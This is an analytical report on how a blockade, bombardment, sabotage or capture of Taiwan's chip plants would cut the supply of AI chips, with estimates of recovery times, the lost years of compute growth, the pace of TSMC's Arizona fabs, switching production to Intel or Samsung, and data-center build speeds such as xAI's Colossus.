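TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips and had over 70 percent of the contract chipmaking market in 2025, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan's Semiconductor Success* (2026). These figures include TSMC's production outside Taiwan, such as the AI chips it now makes in Arizona, so the island's own share is probably a little lower. But *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that, as of August 2025, the Arizona chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. A war could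 therefore prevent chips made outside Taiwan from being packaged, even if the fabs that made them were undamaged.

AI companies can't avoid depending on Taiwan by switching chip designers. Nvidia relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan for its new Vera Rubin system, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD, its main rival, depends on Taiwanese firms to package its chips and build its Helios servers. OpenAI turned to TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

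Servers now bring in much of Taiwan's export income. According to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026), the island exported goods worth $574.3 billion from January to August 2026, 44.2 percent more than a year earlier. Data-processing machines, which include AI servers, made up 33.5 percent of this, or about $192 billion.

The broadcaster TVBS puts Taiwan's share of AI server production above 90 percent, but that figure probably includes Taiwanese companies' factories abroad. Assembly is the easiest stage to move, and companies are already moving some of it. An analyst cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects Taiwan to keep the more valuable work, such as making the boards that hold the processors. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce Department official quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?*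 (2026), likewise expects the "crown jewels" to stay while a growing share of production goes to Arizona.

### Blockade

Taiwan imports about 97 percent of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, so a navy can shut down a chip plant there without attacking it by blocking fuel tankers from reaching the island.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 war games, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in which a blockade of Taiwan begins in 2028. In 21 games, the organizers fixed how far each side could escalate, from boarding merchant ships up to striking Japan and the Chinese mainland. In the other five, the players decided this themselves. After each simulated week, a model calculated which ships had arrived and how this affected Taiwan's economy.

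If nothing gets through a blockade, Taiwan's natural gas runs out in about 10 days, its coal in 7 weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. By the ninth week, Taiwan produces only 20 percent of its normal electricity, just enough for emergency services, according to the briefing in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level.

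The chip plants might stop earlier or later than that, depending on whom the government chose to supply. If they use roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, they could in principle keep running in week nine on half of the power still available. But the government would have to take that power from hospitals and water pumps, and the plants would still need chemicals and spare parts from abroad.

If China stopped ships but not planes, chips would probably keep leaving Taiwan until the plants ran short of power or materials. A few cargo planes could carry a great deal of computing power because chips are so light, but an airlift could replace only a small part of the fuel and other goods that Taiwan normally imports.

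China could also target chip exports. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, argued at the CSIS event that Beijing might call its action a quarantine, presenting it as law enforcement within its own country, and cite violations of Chinese law on making or exporting chips. It could then let in food and fuel while trying to stop AI hardware from leaving. Washington would find that harder to treat as an act of war.

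Whether a full blockade of Taiwan lasts depends largely on the United States. In war games where Taiwan fought alone, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40 percent of the ships heading for the island, but when American forces joined, convoys usually kept it supplied. In one game with American forces, Taiwan's electricity fell to 35 percent of normal but recovered fully within the game's 20 weeks. The United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships in that game, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships.

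The fuel estimates are fairly solid because they follow from how much fuel Taiwan stores and burns. The convoy results are much less certain because no modern navies have fought a battle like this. CSIS assumed that Taiwan would resist and that nobody would use nuclear weapons.

In the CSIS model, Taiwan could keep electricity at 80 percent in week eight, even with no deliveries, if it built larger stocks and made other preparations. Taiwan's economy ministry is already confident in the island's resilience. In July 2026 it rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, former chief executive of Intel, that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

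If a blackout ruined every wafer in progress, normal deliveries would resume about seven months after the fab restarted, because a leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab and the finished chip ships about 16 weeks later. Dies that had already left the fab would fill part of the gap. Engineers could save many wafers if they had a week or two to shut the fab down in an orderly way.

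### Bombardment

Bombing could stop production much faster. Strikes on the power grid would shut down chip fabs, packaging lines and board factories together, even if China hit none of them directly. Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid with some success, even though Ukraine can bring in supplies overland from Poland and Romania. Taiwan has no land borders, so its supplies would have to come by sea or air.

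Replacing a destroyed fab would take years, compared with perhaps months to repair a damaged grid. TSMC owned about half of ASML's lithography machines, according to a 2022 estimate cited by Yadav and Reason in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. ASML usually takes 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine when orders are at normal levels. If it had to replace a large part of all the machines it had ever sold, the last customers in line would wait far longer.

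*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reported on 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The defenders usually kept Taiwan autonomous, though they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Even if Taiwan won such a war, it could lose its chip industry, because TSMC's main fabs are along the west coast, where Chinese troops would probably land.

### Disabling the plants on purpose

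The defenders might also destroy the fabs to keep China from using them. In July 1940 the British navy sank French warships at Mers-el-Kébir so that Germany could not take them. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, notes that policy experts now discuss that attack as a model for TSMC's fabs, and that a US Army journal has published a proposal to bomb the fabs if China invades.

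Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own fabs. The threat would do little to deter Beijing, which wants Taiwan for political reasons, and carrying it out could damage morale and weaken the American case for fighting. They think quiet sabotage is more plausible, because a few people could stop production by ruining delicate equipment, such as the photomasks that carry each chip's pattern.

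Kumar recounts reports from May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML can switch off its extreme ultraviolet machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion of Taiwan to assess the risk. A remote shutdown would stop production of leading-edge wafers but not packaging, which doesn't use these machines. It might also be reversible. If ASML could switch the machines back on after a ceasefire, the fabs might need only weeks to restart, plus the seven months for wafers to pass through the system.

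### Capture

If China took the plants intact, it would have the buildings and machines but not the suppliers. Chipmakers get lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, specialty chemicals from Japan, and design software largely from the United States. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that no single country can carry out the whole chipmaking process, so an invader could not simply take over TSMC's fabs and run them. Yadav and Reason add that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled people to look after them.

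Many of those people might no longer be in Taiwan because, according to Kumar, US officials have considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely, since it would succeed only if the irreplaceable people were correctly identified and were willing to return if needed. So some engineers would probably stay, and China could pay or threaten them.

Losing foreign suppliers would be the bigger obstacle to running captured fabs, at least for a while. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them up, because the sanctions would hurt everyone. If ASML and the Japanese chemical companies resumed sales after a few years, the fabs might run again. American AI companies would get no chips from them in the meantime and perhaps none afterward.

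The recovery times below are rough estimates based on these points and on normal lead times.

| What happens | What stops | Time until normal deliveries to American buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade without bombing | Fuel and materials first, then fabs, packaging and board making | Up to 7 months after power and shipping return |
| Strikes on the power grid | All production on the island | 6–18 months after the strikes end |
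| Strikes on the plants | Whatever the missiles hit | 4–5 years or more for fabs, perhaps 1–2 for packaging |
| Remote shutdown of ASML's machines | Leading-edge wafers, but not packaging | 7–9 months after ASML reverses it |
| Capture | All deliveries to the United States and its allies | Until someone builds the capacity elsewhere |

TSMC has already started on that replacement capacity. It plans to spend $265 billion on 12 chipmaking and packaging plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

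### What it would cost the world economy

In the best-known estimate, from January 2024, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of world output. It assumed that the war would draw in the United States, halt Taiwan's chip exports, disrupt trade with China and alarm investors. It estimated that a blockade without a wider war would cost about 5 percent of world output. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year. Rhodium's figure is lower partly because it leaves out sanctions and most knock-on effects.

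Both estimates predate much of the AI boom, so they probably understate what is now at stake in AI. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and took up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. A deep recession would cut those profits. But if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, AI companies would have more trouble getting chips than money, at least until the new plants opened.

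### How much computing power would be missing

The damage to AI depends on how large the installed stock of chips is compared with new supply. If deliveries have long grown 2.5-fold a year and no chips fail, the stock equals the current annual rate of deliveries divided by ln 2.5 (0.916), or about 1.09 years of supply at today's rate.

Epoch AI's estimates provide a check on this. Chip designers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of the third quarter of 2025 and about 20 million by the end of the year. They therefore sold about 4 million in the fourth quarter, an annual rate of 16 million, and the year-end stock was about 1.25 times that rate. The model gives 1.22 when it also uses average sales over the quarter, which are slightly below the rate on the last day because sales are growing.

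Now assume that a war stops 90 percent of new supply and that the remaining 10 percent stays flat:

1. Set annual supply on the first day of the war at 1, which makes the stock 1.09.
2. Two years of supply at 0.1 a year add 0.2, so the stock reaches 1.29.
3. That is 1.18 times the stock on the first day.
4. Without the war, two years of growth at 2.5-fold would have multiplied the stock by 6.25.
5. The shortfall is 6.25 divided by 1.18, or about 5.3-fold. At 2.5-fold a year, that is 1.8 years of growth.

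The 90 percent figure is an assumption based on TSMC's share of advanced chips. It could be too low for the first year, because American fabs would still depend on Taiwanese packaging, and too high for later years, as Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants expand. Chinese chipmakers would also keep producing, but not for American buyers.

Chips also fail, and Epoch AI estimates that they typically last 3 to 6 years. Companies would keep old chips running longer in a shortage, so the last column below assumes only 10 percent of the stock fails each year, in peace and in war.

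| New supply lost | Stock after two years (start = 1) | Shortfall against trend | Years of growth lost | Years lost with 10% annual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.92 | 3.3-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 1.46 | 4.3-fold | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.18 | 5.3-fold | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 6.3-fold | 2.0 | 2.2 |

If 90 percent of supply is lost and 10 percent of chips fail each year, the stock of chips is about the same size at the end of the two years as at the start. If 20 percent fail each year, the stock shrinks by almost a fifth, and the loss equals 2.2 years of growth.

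The time lost hardly depends on how fast supply was growing before the war. If supply had only been doubling each year, the shortfall would be 3.5-fold instead of 5.3-fold, but it would still equal 1.8 years of growth. In two years, the remaining 10 percent of production delivers what the whole industry used to deliver in about 0.2 years, so AI companies lose about 1.8 of the two years.

The length of the interruption therefore matters more than whether a war stops 75 or 95 percent of supply. A three-month blackout followed by a seven-month restart would set growth back by at most about ten months. Losing 90 percent of supply for four years would set it back by about 3.7 years.

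These figures describe a delay in hardware. AI companies could reduce this delay by using chips that had shipped but were not yet running when the war began. But the calculation excludes attacks on data centers, which could lengthen the delay.

### Do chips deter a war or invite one?

Many people in Taiwan and the United States believe that Taiwan's chip industry protects it as a "silicon shield". They think China won't attack because it would lose chips its economy needs, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer ties between American and Taiwanese AI companies could reinforce the shield. Taiwanese firms committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries under a January 2026 trade agreement.

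Pham and Scholten think the shield is real but that most people misunderstand how it works. In their view, an invasion would be self-defeating because TSMC's plants depend on suppliers China can't capture. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, an invader could seize the plants and profit from them, much as Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. Pham and Scholten concede that ordinary trade deters little, even in large volumes. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite its energy trade with Europe, and it found other buyers with manageable disruption.

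Pham and Scholten's argument applies to a war to capture the plants, but much less to a blockade meant to keep the chips from the United States, because China would not need working plants for that. They themselves cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argued that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. American export controls have already cut China off from most of TSMC's best AI chips, so China has less left to lose.

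Powers-Riggs and Bresnick go further, suggesting that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might see a move against Taiwan as a way to both win the island and stop American progress. The incentive would be strongest before the Arizona plants could replace Taiwan's. The two analysts also see reasons for doubt, because China's economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and its leaders may not believe that human-level AI is close. They expect politics to matter more to Beijing than AI.

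The Council on Foreign Relations puts even more weight on politics, arguing that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed and would want it even if it had no chip industry. Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. A government that planned to seize TSMC for its chips would be unlikely to consider cutting its own companies off from them.

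This is good evidence against capture as a motive, but compatible with a blockade. The less China relies on Taiwanese chips, the less a blockade would harm it. However, the Council also finds that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones since May 2026, so China has less reason to fear falling hopelessly behind.

Beijing has another reason to hesitate. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and a blockade would leave it in place. Even with 90 percent of new supply gone, American compute would still grow about 18 percent in two years. To match that level, China would have to increase its own compute more than eightfold, which would take more than two years even at 2.5-fold growth a year. The war would probably slow China's chip production too. A blockade meant to gain an advantage in AI would therefore make sense only to leaders who expect a long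 confrontation and trust their own chipmakers to keep growing during it.

Dependence on chips may affect whether the United States joins a war more than whether China starts one. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that TSMC's American investments could look like a bribe for military protection. He argues that protecting chip plants can't justify fighting a nuclear power close to its coast. The Council instead wants Washington to use its dependence to make the business case for stability at home and in Beijing. American intervention could keep Taiwan supplied through a blockade, as it usually did in the CSIS games, but it could also widen the war. In two of the five games without limits on escalation, American missiles hit the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan.

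## Replacing the lost chip plants: TSMC in Arizona, Intel and Samsung

If a war closed Taiwan's chip plants for years, the delay to AI would depend on how quickly plants elsewhere could replace them. The best evidence comes from Phoenix, Arizona, which TSMC chose in 2020 as the site of its first advanced American plant. TSMC broke ground on its fifth plant there on 4 December 2026, but so far only the first makes chips.

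### Six years in Arizona

TSMC says its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. In the table, the company's latest targets come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the dates for installing machines come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Names such as 3 nm and A16 label generations of the manufacturing process and no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip.

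| Fab | Process | Announced | Machines go in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | 2020 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | December 2022 | Late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | By April 2024 | September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not stated | March 2025 | No date | By 2030, reportedly |
| Fifth | Not stated; the site should eventually get A14 | March 2025 | No date | No date |

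The first fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and the second should take almost five. Both fit Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab, based on about two and a half to three years of construction plus time for permits and planning.

Epoch AI's other estimate, two years for a major upgrade, also looks about right. TSMC's first Arizona fab took two years from the arrival of its first machines to volume production. TSMC hopes to cut this to about a year at the second fab, but a company starting from scratch would first have to wait 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines.

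These schedules partly reflect demand, so they are not the fastest possible. TSMC finished the second fab's building in 2025, but it had no production machines for about a year. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported, the company decided to start production earlier than the planned 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner. In a war, an empty building like this could save two years or more of construction.

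TSMC's first Arizona fab makes about 30,000 wafers a month. Handel Jones, who runs the research firm International Business Strategies, told the New York Times that TSMC's plants in Taiwan make 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. He put Arizona's share of TSMC's supply at 10 to 12 percent. Other reports support his figure for Taiwan. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) gives up to 175,000 wafers a month for 3 nm, and *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (TechNode, 2026) projects another 100,000 for the newer 2 nm generation.

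Arizona's share of revenue is much smaller. The fab brought in just over NT$40 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 3 percent of TSMC's total, according to Sun Media (2026, in Chinese). Wafers made on an older process sell for less, and TSMC's total also includes revenue from packaging and older kinds of chips. Arizona's process technology will stay behind for some time, because Taiwanese rules require TSMC's overseas plants to be at least one generation behind its plants in Taiwan.

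Even so, 30,000 wafers a month could supply dies for about 14 million H100-equivalents a year. A wafer fits about 60 dies the size of Nvidia's largest, and this estimate assumes that 40 of them work and that each matches an H100. Worldwide sales were running at 16 million H100-equivalents a year in late 2025. If they have grown 2.5-fold since then, the rate is now about 40 million, and the fab could supply about a third of that if it made nothing else. At present it makes many other products, including more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026.

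Trump expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants will open fast enough, partly because Arizona is short of workers and water.

### What delayed the first fab

When TSMC began installing machines at its Arizona fab in December 2022, it expected to start production in early 2024, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. The fab was more than six months late. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people to install the machines and that workers complained about safety and management. The company reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

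Permits would be the easiest of these delays to shorten in a war. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that they take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law sets officials deadlines for some of them. Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit* suggests that TSMC was ready to build its third fab well before it was allowed to. Congress or the president could waive many of the permitting steps. The government could also pay for night shifts, and priority orders could put a fab first in line for American equipment.

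Skilled labor is harder to secure. The U.S. government could issue visas to Taiwanese technicians within days, but that would help only if they could leave Taiwan. About 87 percent of TSMC's employees work there, and the company brought several of its regular contractors from Taiwan to build the Arizona site.

Emergency powers could do least to improve yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Engineers raise yield by changing one step of the process, making more wafers and testing the result. Each wafer takes three months to make, so they can complete only about four full rounds a year, though they can test parts of the process more quickly.

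A team starting a new process without help from Taiwan should expect yield to rise much more slowly than it did at TSMC's Arizona plant. Arizona's early yield was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan, but Patel and colleagues point out that Taiwanese engineers had already spent more than two years perfecting the 4 nm process. Most of Arizona's early output was also small chips, which are easier to make because a speck of dust ruins less of the wafer.

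Supplies can also fail after a fab opens. In 2025 an outage at the company that supplies gases to TSMC's Arizona fab sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the outage may not explain all of the drop. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not yet opened plants in Arizona, so a blockade could similarly disrupt production even if no one attacked the fab.

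With Taiwanese help, a wartime government might get a new fab running in about three years. This assumes a baseline of four and a half years, minus a year saved on permits and planning and six months saved on construction. Without that help, training people and raising yield could easily take up the time saved on permits.

### Machines, packaging and memory

**Lithography machines.** Replacing Taiwan's output would take about two years of ASML's entire production of extreme ultraviolet machines, which is a large number but not an impossible one. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. If each machine can print 80,000 layers a month and each wafer needs 25 such layers, one machine supports 3,200 wafers a month, and a year's production supports about 140,000 wafers a month.

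Some of the lithography machines would arrive quickly, because ASML could redirect those it was already building for Taiwan. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said on a 2026 earnings call that the company works with toolmakers well in advance and expects no bottlenecks, according to AllMind. But the redirected machines would need finished cleanrooms, and few of those are empty. A fab also needs hundreds of other machines, many of them from Japan.

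Packaging would be the tightest limit in the first year. Nvidia's Arizona dies still go to Taiwan for a type of packaging TSMC calls CoWoS. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028 as the reported opening date for two such plants. But the research firm TrendForce reports that the first plant will focus on a different method, which stacks dies, so CoWoS would still depend on Taiwan. Meanwhile, TSMC is turning Taibao, a city in southern Taiwan, into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*.

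Packaging plants are easier to build than fabs. Intel can already mount memory beside processors at its plants in New Mexico, and other companies do similar work in South Korea. Adapting their methods to Nvidia's dies might take 6 to 12 months for small volumes and 1 to 2 years for large ones. Until then, most of Arizona's AI dies would sit in storage.

High-bandwidth memory is one of the main limits on AI chip production in peacetime, but it might not be in a war that cut accelerator packaging to a tenth, because the need for memory would fall by about as much. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea, so supply would be ample if the country stayed out of the fighting and could still ship. Micron makes much of its own in Taiwan and Japan. The newest SK Hynix stacks also use a base chip made by TSMC, so SK Hynix would have to go back to an older design or find another supplier.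 If South Korea's plants stopped too, building more fabs in Arizona would not relieve the memory shortage.

### What Intel and Samsung could make

Intel and Samsung are the only other companies outside China that make leading-edge processors in volume. Intel began volume production on 18A, its newest process, in Arizona in late 2025. It uses most of this capacity for its own PC and server processors and has few large outside customers. TSMC made Intel's AI accelerator, Gaudi 3. Intel has delayed its planned Ohio fabs until 2030 or later.

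Samsung makes leading-edge chips in South Korea and has built a fab in Taylor, Texas. It announced the fab in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024, but delayed the opening to 2026, largely because it lacked customers. In 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract to have AI chips made there. Samsung has had trouble with yield on its newest processes, but in a war it would no longer lack customers, because Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Nvidia would all be trying to get the same wafers.

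None of them could simply send Samsung or Intel the files they now send TSMC. A chip's logic can stay mostly the same, but its physical layout depends on the exact transistors and wiring that each process allows. The move would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers redo the layout with the new maker's design rules and replace the ready-made circuits that exist only for TSMC's process, such as the links to memory. This takes 6 to 9 months.
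2. The new maker produces a set of masks and the first test wafers, which takes about 4 months.
3. Engineers test the chips and fix mistakes. Serious ones mean new masks and another 3 to 6 months.
4. The fab starts volume production, and finished accelerators ship about 7 months later.

These estimated durations add up to between 17 and 26 months. AI agents could shorten the first step, but not the time wafers spend in the fab. The process has worked before. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the same iPhone processor in 2015, and Nvidia used Samsung for its gaming chips in 2020. But both companies planned those moves in peacetime, and Samsung had capacity available.

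It would be quicker to make chips that a surviving plant already produces. TSMC's Arizona plant already makes 4 nm chips for Nvidia, so the government could devote the whole fab to them without any redesign. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the 3 nm process and would have to wait for the second fab.

### Why estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

Published estimates of how long it would take to replace TSMC vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up, and a prediction from a discussion that world microprocessor output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". Patel and colleagues write that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take decades.

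Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. Catching up with TSMC could mean making chips as good as TSMC's. That is conceivable in 20 months, since Samsung and Intel are only a generation or two behind. But a company can match TSMC's process and still make a tenth as many wafers. TSMC's experience in Arizona is strong evidence that replacing its volume would take longer than 20 months. TSMC knows the process, has the money and finished its second building there in 2025, but still needs about two years after that to reach volume production.

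The 15-year estimate covers all microprocessors, and a setback that long would require far more damage than the loss of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. Fabs in Arizona, Texas and South Korea already make chips much better than those of the early 2000s. For output to stay so low for 15 years, the war would have to cut these plants off from machines, spare parts and chemicals, or leave governments too poor to rebuild. That could happen in a war with attacks on homelands, but it seems unlikely after a war limited to Taiwan, because TSMC plans to have several more fabs in Arizona by about 2030.

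As long as the Arizona fab and its engineers survive, rebuilding would not have to start from nothing, which is the assumption behind the estimate of decades.

### A wartime estimate

The estimate below dates from December 2026. It assumes that Taiwan's plants stop at the end of the month and stay shut, that no one attacks the plants in the United States or South Korea, and that chemicals from Japan keep arriving. The figures are leading-edge wafers per month outside Taiwan and China. The world outside China currently has capacity for about 335,000 wafers per month, with 275,000 in Taiwan, 30,000 in Arizona, and a guess of 30,000 at Samsung and Intel that outside customers could use.

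| Access to | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese engineers and new Dutch and Japanese machines | 70,000 | 120,000 | 250,000 |
| New machines only | 60,000 | 95,000 | 180,000 |
| Taiwanese engineers only | 65,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| Neither | 55,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 |

The top row uses an assumed eventual output of 30,000 wafers a month for each Arizona fab. This matches the first fab's output and the planned 3 nm output that PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)* lists for the second. At the end of 2027, the second fab adds only 5,000. A year later, it reaches full output and the third adds 10,000. By the end of 2030, five fabs make 150,000, which requires the fifth to open about as fast as a wartime program could open it. Samsung and Intel's output grows from 35,000 to 50,000 and then 100,000.

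Without Taiwanese engineers, the second fab opens about a year late, and only three Arizona fabs are producing by 2030, at slightly below full output. If no new machines arrive, Arizona can use only those delivered before the war, and output falls after 2028 as parts wear out. Losing Japanese chemicals as well could stop nearly all production within months.

Engineers and machines matter about equally in the first year, when hardly any new capacity could open. By the fourth year the machines matter far more, because Americans and South Koreans can learn to run a fab by then, but no one could build a substitute for ASML.

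Deliveries of AI chips would fall further than wafer output at first and then recover faster. At the end of 2027, the Arizona wafers could support about a third of the late-2026 rate of AI chip sales, but limited packaging capacity would probably hold deliveries to about a tenth of that rate. With both engineers and machines, deliveries might reach a third to a half of the 2026 rate by the end of 2028. By the end of 2030, deliveries could reach about 60 million H100-equivalents a year, or one and a half times the 2026 rate, if half of all wafers went to AI and packaging had caught up. If sales had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have been 39 times the 2026 rate by then, though chip plants probably couldn't have sustained that growth even in peacetime.

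## Building data centers at emergency speed: xAI's Colossus and gigawatt sites

Data centers take much less time to build than chip plants. The fastest-built large one so far is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its Grok models. In September 2024, Musk announced that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running there after 122 days of work (Fortune, 2024). Projects of that size usually take one to two years.

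### How xAI did it

Contractors had told Musk the project would take 18 to 24 months, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. xAI saved much of that time by moving into an empty factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020, so it didn't have to clear land or put up a building.

The factory had only 15 megawatts of power, about a tenth of what 100,000 chips needed. The local grid couldn't supply the rest, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*.

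Buyers at the time typically waited tens of weeks for H100s. Since 122 days is only about 17 weeks, xAI must have arranged most of its chip order before the work began. Counting back 122 days from the launch gives a start date in early May, but Fortune says xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. So the 122 days probably leave out much of the ordering and include some work that didn't depend on the site.

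xAI's next figure also needs care. The company says it doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates that level to February 2025, five and a half months after the launch.

The dispute over permits came later. In May 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the site, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Colossus had been running for ten months by July, when the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines after months of argument with environmental groups, as Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility* reports.

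### Colossus 2 and the other gigawatt sites

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, used a similar approach for a much larger site nearby. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows its construction through satellite images. The figures are for IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other losses add another 20 to 40 percent.

| Date | What happened | IT power |
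|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Builders start clearing land beside an existing building | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, turbines not fully connected | 0 |
| October 2025 | First chips running | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Second group of chips running | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Third group running | 946 MW |
| February 2027 | Projected completion of the third building | 1,531 MW |

The research firm SemiAnalysis credits xAI with building in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. The chillers were in place about six months after land clearing began, but the first chips didn't start running until nearly eight months after it began. xAI then took eight months to go from the first 200 megawatts to nearly a gigawatt, which Bisnow had thought might take three.

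Residents and officials in Tennessee objected to the turbines in Memphis, so xAI bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators soon gave it temporary approval to run turbines. ServerNews (2026, in Russian) reports that xAI has since faced new litigation over the turbines and a threatened fine of $6.1 million over construction in Mississippi. The fine would be about 0.02 percent of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site has cost, so a company in a hurry might decide to build first and pay the fine later.

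Other companies have taken longer. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was farmland in early 2024 and had about 525 megawatts in 2025, according to Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. By November 2026 it had 1,037 megawatts, more than any other AI data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 megawatts a little over two years after construction began, slightly more than San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. These capacities are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

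The sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Builders seem to be getting faster. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach full size in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects that to happen in 2028.

### What holds up each step

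Most of the times below are rough estimates. Several steps can happen at once, so the slowest one largely determines when a site opens.

| Step | Usual time in late 2026 | Main limits | With emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 6–12 months, longer if residents object | Zoning, air permits, lawsuits | Weeks |
| Shell | 6–12 months | Builders, steel | 4–6 months, or none in an empty factory |
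| Cooling | 6–12 months, alongside the shell | Chillers, pipefitters | 4–6 months |
| Grid connection | 3–5 years | Grid queues, large transformers (2–3 years) | 3–12 months if other users give up power |
| On-site power | About 6 years for a new gas turbine, months for a used one | Turbine factories | 3–12 months for buyers at the front of the line |
| Wiring, racks and chips | 5 months after the roof is finished | Electricians, chip deliveries | 2–3 months |

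The five months in the last row come from Epoch AI, which assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power isn't ready.

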